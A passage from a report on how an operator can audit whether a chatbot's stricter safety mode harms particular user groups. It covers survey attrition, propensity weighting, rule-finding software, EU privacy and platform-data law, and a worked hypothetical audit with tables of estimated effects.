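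People who leave the service cause a similar problem. Suppose half of a group would score 40 on a wellbeing survey and the other half 80, and the mode changes nobody's score. If it drives away 40% of the low scorers, the average among those who remain is 65 instead of 60, and the mode seems to help by 5 points. A survey inside the app would produce this error. The operator should email the survey to everyone on a fixed date after assignment, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, and count each person in the arm they started in.

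### Recording each user's chance of getting the measure

The operator should store each user's arm, the date of assignment and the probability of getting the measure. These probabilities often change during a launch. Suppose the operator gives the mode to 10% of new users in one week and 50% in the next, with equal numbers joining each week. The mode has no effect on scores, but the second week falls in exam season, so users average 70 in the first week and 60 in the second. Pooling the two weeks gives an average of 61.7 with the mode and 66.4 without it, a false loss of almost 5 points. With the stored probabilities, the analyst can weight the users correctly and get an effect of zero.

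### Choosing the characteristics

As in a paired test, rules should use only characteristics fixed before the measure began. The simplest safeguard is to copy every characteristic on the day before assignment and use nothing recorded later. A user who joined that day has no history, so a rule can describe them only by what they provided at sign-up, such as their language or stated age.

The auditor may also want to keep some characteristics out of the rules, such as those the operator could not lawfully act on. *Interpretable Discovery and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Khoshnevis, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the manual for the Causal Rule Ensemble software, describes a setting that limits which characteristics can form rules, while the models that estimate effects still use all of them.

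By default, the software uses half the data to find rules, allows up to three conditions per rule and drops rules that apply to fewer than 1% or more than 99% of users. It also generates at most 50 candidate rules, which is few for an audit, so an auditor looking for a small group should raise that limit. The default method estimates the propensity scores even when the operator set them, but the auditor can instead supply effect estimates calculated with the true probabilities. To keep the splitting honest, the auditor has to calculate these estimates separately for the search data and the held-out data.

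The operator of an assistant usually has records of account age, language, country, device, subscription plan and times of use. It rarely has records of ethnicity, disability or distress, and would have to infer them from what people write. Inference errors put other people in the group. Suppose 5% of users are in distress and lose 6 points from the stricter mode, while everyone else gains 4. A classifier flags 80% of the distressed users, along with some of the others.

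| Other users wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users in distress | Effect on the flagged group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | −4.1 |
| 5% | 46% | −0.6 |
| 10% | 30% | +1.0 |

If 5% of users outside the group are wrongly flagged, a serious loss looks trivial, and detecting it takes about 110 times as many users in the group. If 10% are wrongly flagged, the reversal disappears.

The blurred estimate is the right one if the operator would use the same classifier to decide whom to exempt, because it measures the effect on flagged users. To judge what the mode does to people in distress, the operator needs a better classifier or a survey of those people. Bi and colleagues recommend that an analysis state what a group means and how future members would be assigned to it, which would distinguish flagged users from people in distress.

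### What privacy and discrimination law allow

The characteristics that are hardest to infer are often the ones that privacy law protects most. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and health. A score for distress would probably count as health data.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias covered only providers of high-risk AI systems until 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus and now in force, extended it to companies that provide or use other AI systems. The exception would therefore cover the operator of a general chatbot.

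The exception in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* is narrow, and it allows companies to look for bias without requiring them to. For a general chatbot, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also record its reasons, control access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary.

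It is not yet clear whether a search for groups harmed by a safety measure counts as bias detection. Checking whether a stricter mode worsens the mental health of one ethnic group would seem to qualify. A search for frustration among people with new accounts might not, but the auditor needs no sensitive data for it.

Discrimination law matters more once the operator has found a harmed group. An exemption based on ethnic origin would treat people differently on a protected ground, and the deletion rule would eventually require the operator to delete the records needed to apply the exemption. Even an exemption based on language could be indirect discrimination if it left one ethnic group with less protection. When a rule that identifies a harmed group uses such characteristics, changing the measure for everyone is likely to be safer than exempting the group.

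Article 4a also forbids other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data. An outside auditor could still write the analysis code, have the operator run it and receive only the totals for each group.

### What outside auditors can see

An operator auditing itself may prefer to find no harmed groups, which is a good reason to involve outsiders. In the EU, their main route to data is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines. The article's provision on publicly accessible data is little help with a chatbot, because its conversations and experiments are private. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, but only for researchers vetted by a national regulator. Under guidance from the European Commission (2025), they may use the data to assess measures that reduce risk, which is close to what an audit for harmed groups does.

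According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT came under these rules as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations. These include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing.

ChatGPT's DSA designation is based on its web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that ordinary chat might also count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they leave the question open. If it does not count, researchers might be unable to request data about a stricter mode for conversations about self-harm.

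Researchers have gained very little from Article 40(4) so far. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, 103 researchers surveyed in 2025 by Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, planned to make about 602 requests in the first year. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, seven months after applications opened, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access.

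In his conference notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, Bruns (2026) reports that regulators had still approved no applications for such access by mid-September. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote earlier that month that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using it to investigate Google. These accounts conflict, unless AlgorithmWatch had applied but was still waiting for approval.

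Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria for applicants. They must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, which would exclude most auditing firms. They must also show that they can protect the data they request and that they need all of it.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how hard it is to get data from a platform. They requested TikTok data on political content on the day applications opened in October 2025. The Irish regulator refused in February 2026 because they had failed five of the seven criteria. They had not proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start.

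An auditor of safety measures also does not know which experiments a company has run. Bruns notes that researchers asked for data from platforms' A/B tests, which randomly give users different versions of a product. Such data would be ideal for an audit, but applicants have to guess what exists because the data catalogues that platforms must provide are still superficial. If the company launched a measure for everyone at once, it has no untreated control group whose data an auditor could request.

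The DSA also requires yearly risk assessments and reports from outside auditors. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found this year's documents long and often hard to understand. An operator could publish group effects in its risk assessment, where researchers without special access could read them.

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to such an audit is post-market monitoring, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* describes as collecting and reviewing experience with a system to see whether it needs correction. This duty applies to high-risk systems, and a general assistant is not high-risk just because many people use it.

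Most systems also won't face these obligations for some time. Orrick gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, says the monitoring duty starts on 2 August 2026 for some product-related systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans, and could use them to ask for effects by group as well as averages.

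The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than any researcher. The Omnibus put it in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of a designated search engine, so it supervises ChatGPT on both grounds. It can appoint independent auditors and order a company to give access to a system, explain it and keep data, which could include the assignment records that an audit needs. But the Office has these powers to enforce the AI Act, and a measure that makes some users worse off does not necessarily break that law.

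### An invented audit

The following audit is hypothetical. An operator randomly assigns 200,000 users to two equal arms, one with a stricter mode and one without. All have had accounts for at least 30 days, so the operator has a record of their earlier use. The outcome is a wellbeing score, with a standard deviation of 20 points, from a survey emailed 30 days after assignment. We assume for now that everyone answers.

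The operator uses 50,000 users to find rules and picks the 20 whose users the measure seems to harm most. Without changing that list, it then compares the arms within each rule's group among the other 150,000 users. One rule is "writes mostly in a language other than English, and mostly at night". This rule covers 5% of those users, or 3,750 per arm, so the difference between arms has a standard error of √(2/3,750) = 0.023 standard deviations.

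| Held-out users | Users per arm | Estimated effect (standard deviations) | Effect ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 75,000 | +0.10 | 19.4 |
| Non-English, at night (5%) | 3,750 | −0.08 | −3.5 |
| Everyone outside that rule | 71,250 | +0.11 | 20.7 |
| Another rule on the list (2%) | 1,500 | −0.08 | −2.2 |

With a Bonferroni correction for 20 rules, the threshold is about 3.0 standard errors, so the first rule passes. The users it covers lose an estimated 1.6 points, with a corrected interval from 0.2 to 3.0, which is a reversal of the average gain of 2 points across all users.

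The other rule has the same estimated loss but covers too few users to pass the held-out test, so the operator should list it as unresolved. The audit could easily have missed the first rule too. Even if that group's true loss is 0.08 standard deviations, the held-out test had only a 67% chance of confirming it. The search also had to select the rule first, and with the 1,250 users per arm it covered there, a loss of that size was only two standard errors.

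Missing survey answers could invalidate the result. Suppose 90% of the group answer without the mode and only 85% with it. If the mode discouraged the happiest members from answering, and scores follow a bell curve, the mode could appear to cause a loss of up to 0.12 standard deviations without harming anyone, which is more than the estimated loss. The operator should therefore report response rates by arm for every rule, and follow up on missing answers most persistently in the flagged groups.

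Without random assignment, the same estimate would be much weaker evidence. If distressed users score 20 points lower than others, and 54% of the group's members with the mode are distressed compared with 46% of those without it, that difference alone could account for the whole loss of 1.6 points. The operator would have to estimate the propensity scores, run a sensitivity analysis and treat the rule as a hypothesis to test in a random holdout.

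The arms would probably also be unequal. With 1,500 members in one arm and 6,000 in the other, the standard error would rise to 0.029, and the estimate would be only 2.8 standard errors from zero. The rule would then fail the test even without confounding.

### Deciding what to do about a flagged group

The operator should start with a new randomised test limited to people who meet the rule. The true loss is probably smaller than estimated, because no estimate under 0.07 could have passed the first test. A new test designed to detect a loss of 0.05 needs about 6,300 people per arm.

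In the meantime, engineers can read the group's conversations, with suitable privacy controls, to look for a cause. They might find that the stricter mode refers people to an English-language helpline that closes at midnight. The new test could then have three arms: the current stricter mode, no stricter mode, and a stricter mode with a helpline suited to the user's language and the time of day. It would need about 19,000 members of the group, which a service could find among 400,000 users who were not in the first audit. Because some members keep a mode that may be harming them, the operator should set an end date and have someone independent check the results during the test.

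If the redesigned mode removes the loss, the operator can give it to everyone, so nobody loses protection or has to prove that they belong to a group. If the redesign fails but the test confirms the harm, the operator has to weigh an exemption against leaving the mode alone. If the test finds no loss and its interval excludes any loss that would matter, the operator should change nothing.

Exempting a group can hurt some of its members. An average loss of 1.6 points could mean that 90% of members lose 4 points and 10% gain 20. If that 10% are people at risk of self-harm, exempting the whole group would take the mode away from those who need it most. The first audit could not rule this out. If one person in 1,000 attempted suicide during the month, each arm of the group would contain about four cases, too few to detect even a doubling. So a better average wellbeing score is not enough to justify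 removing a protection against suicide. The operator could keep the parts of the mode that deal with self-harm and exempt the group from the rest.

People outside the group may also claim to belong to it. In a service with a million users, exempting the 50,000 members would save them 80,000 points in total. Each outsider who gets the exemption loses an average gain of 2.2 points, so about 36,000 outsiders, less than 4% of the other users, would cancel the benefit. The damage could be greater if the people most eager to escape the mode are those it protects most.

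False claims are easiest when an exemption depends on something people can change in a moment, such as a language setting. Months of past use are harder to fake, but requiring them would exclude genuine members with new accounts. Keeping the rule secret might help for a while, though vetted researchers under the DSA have to publish their results. Before granting an exemption, the operator should estimate how many outsiders would claim it and what they would lose.
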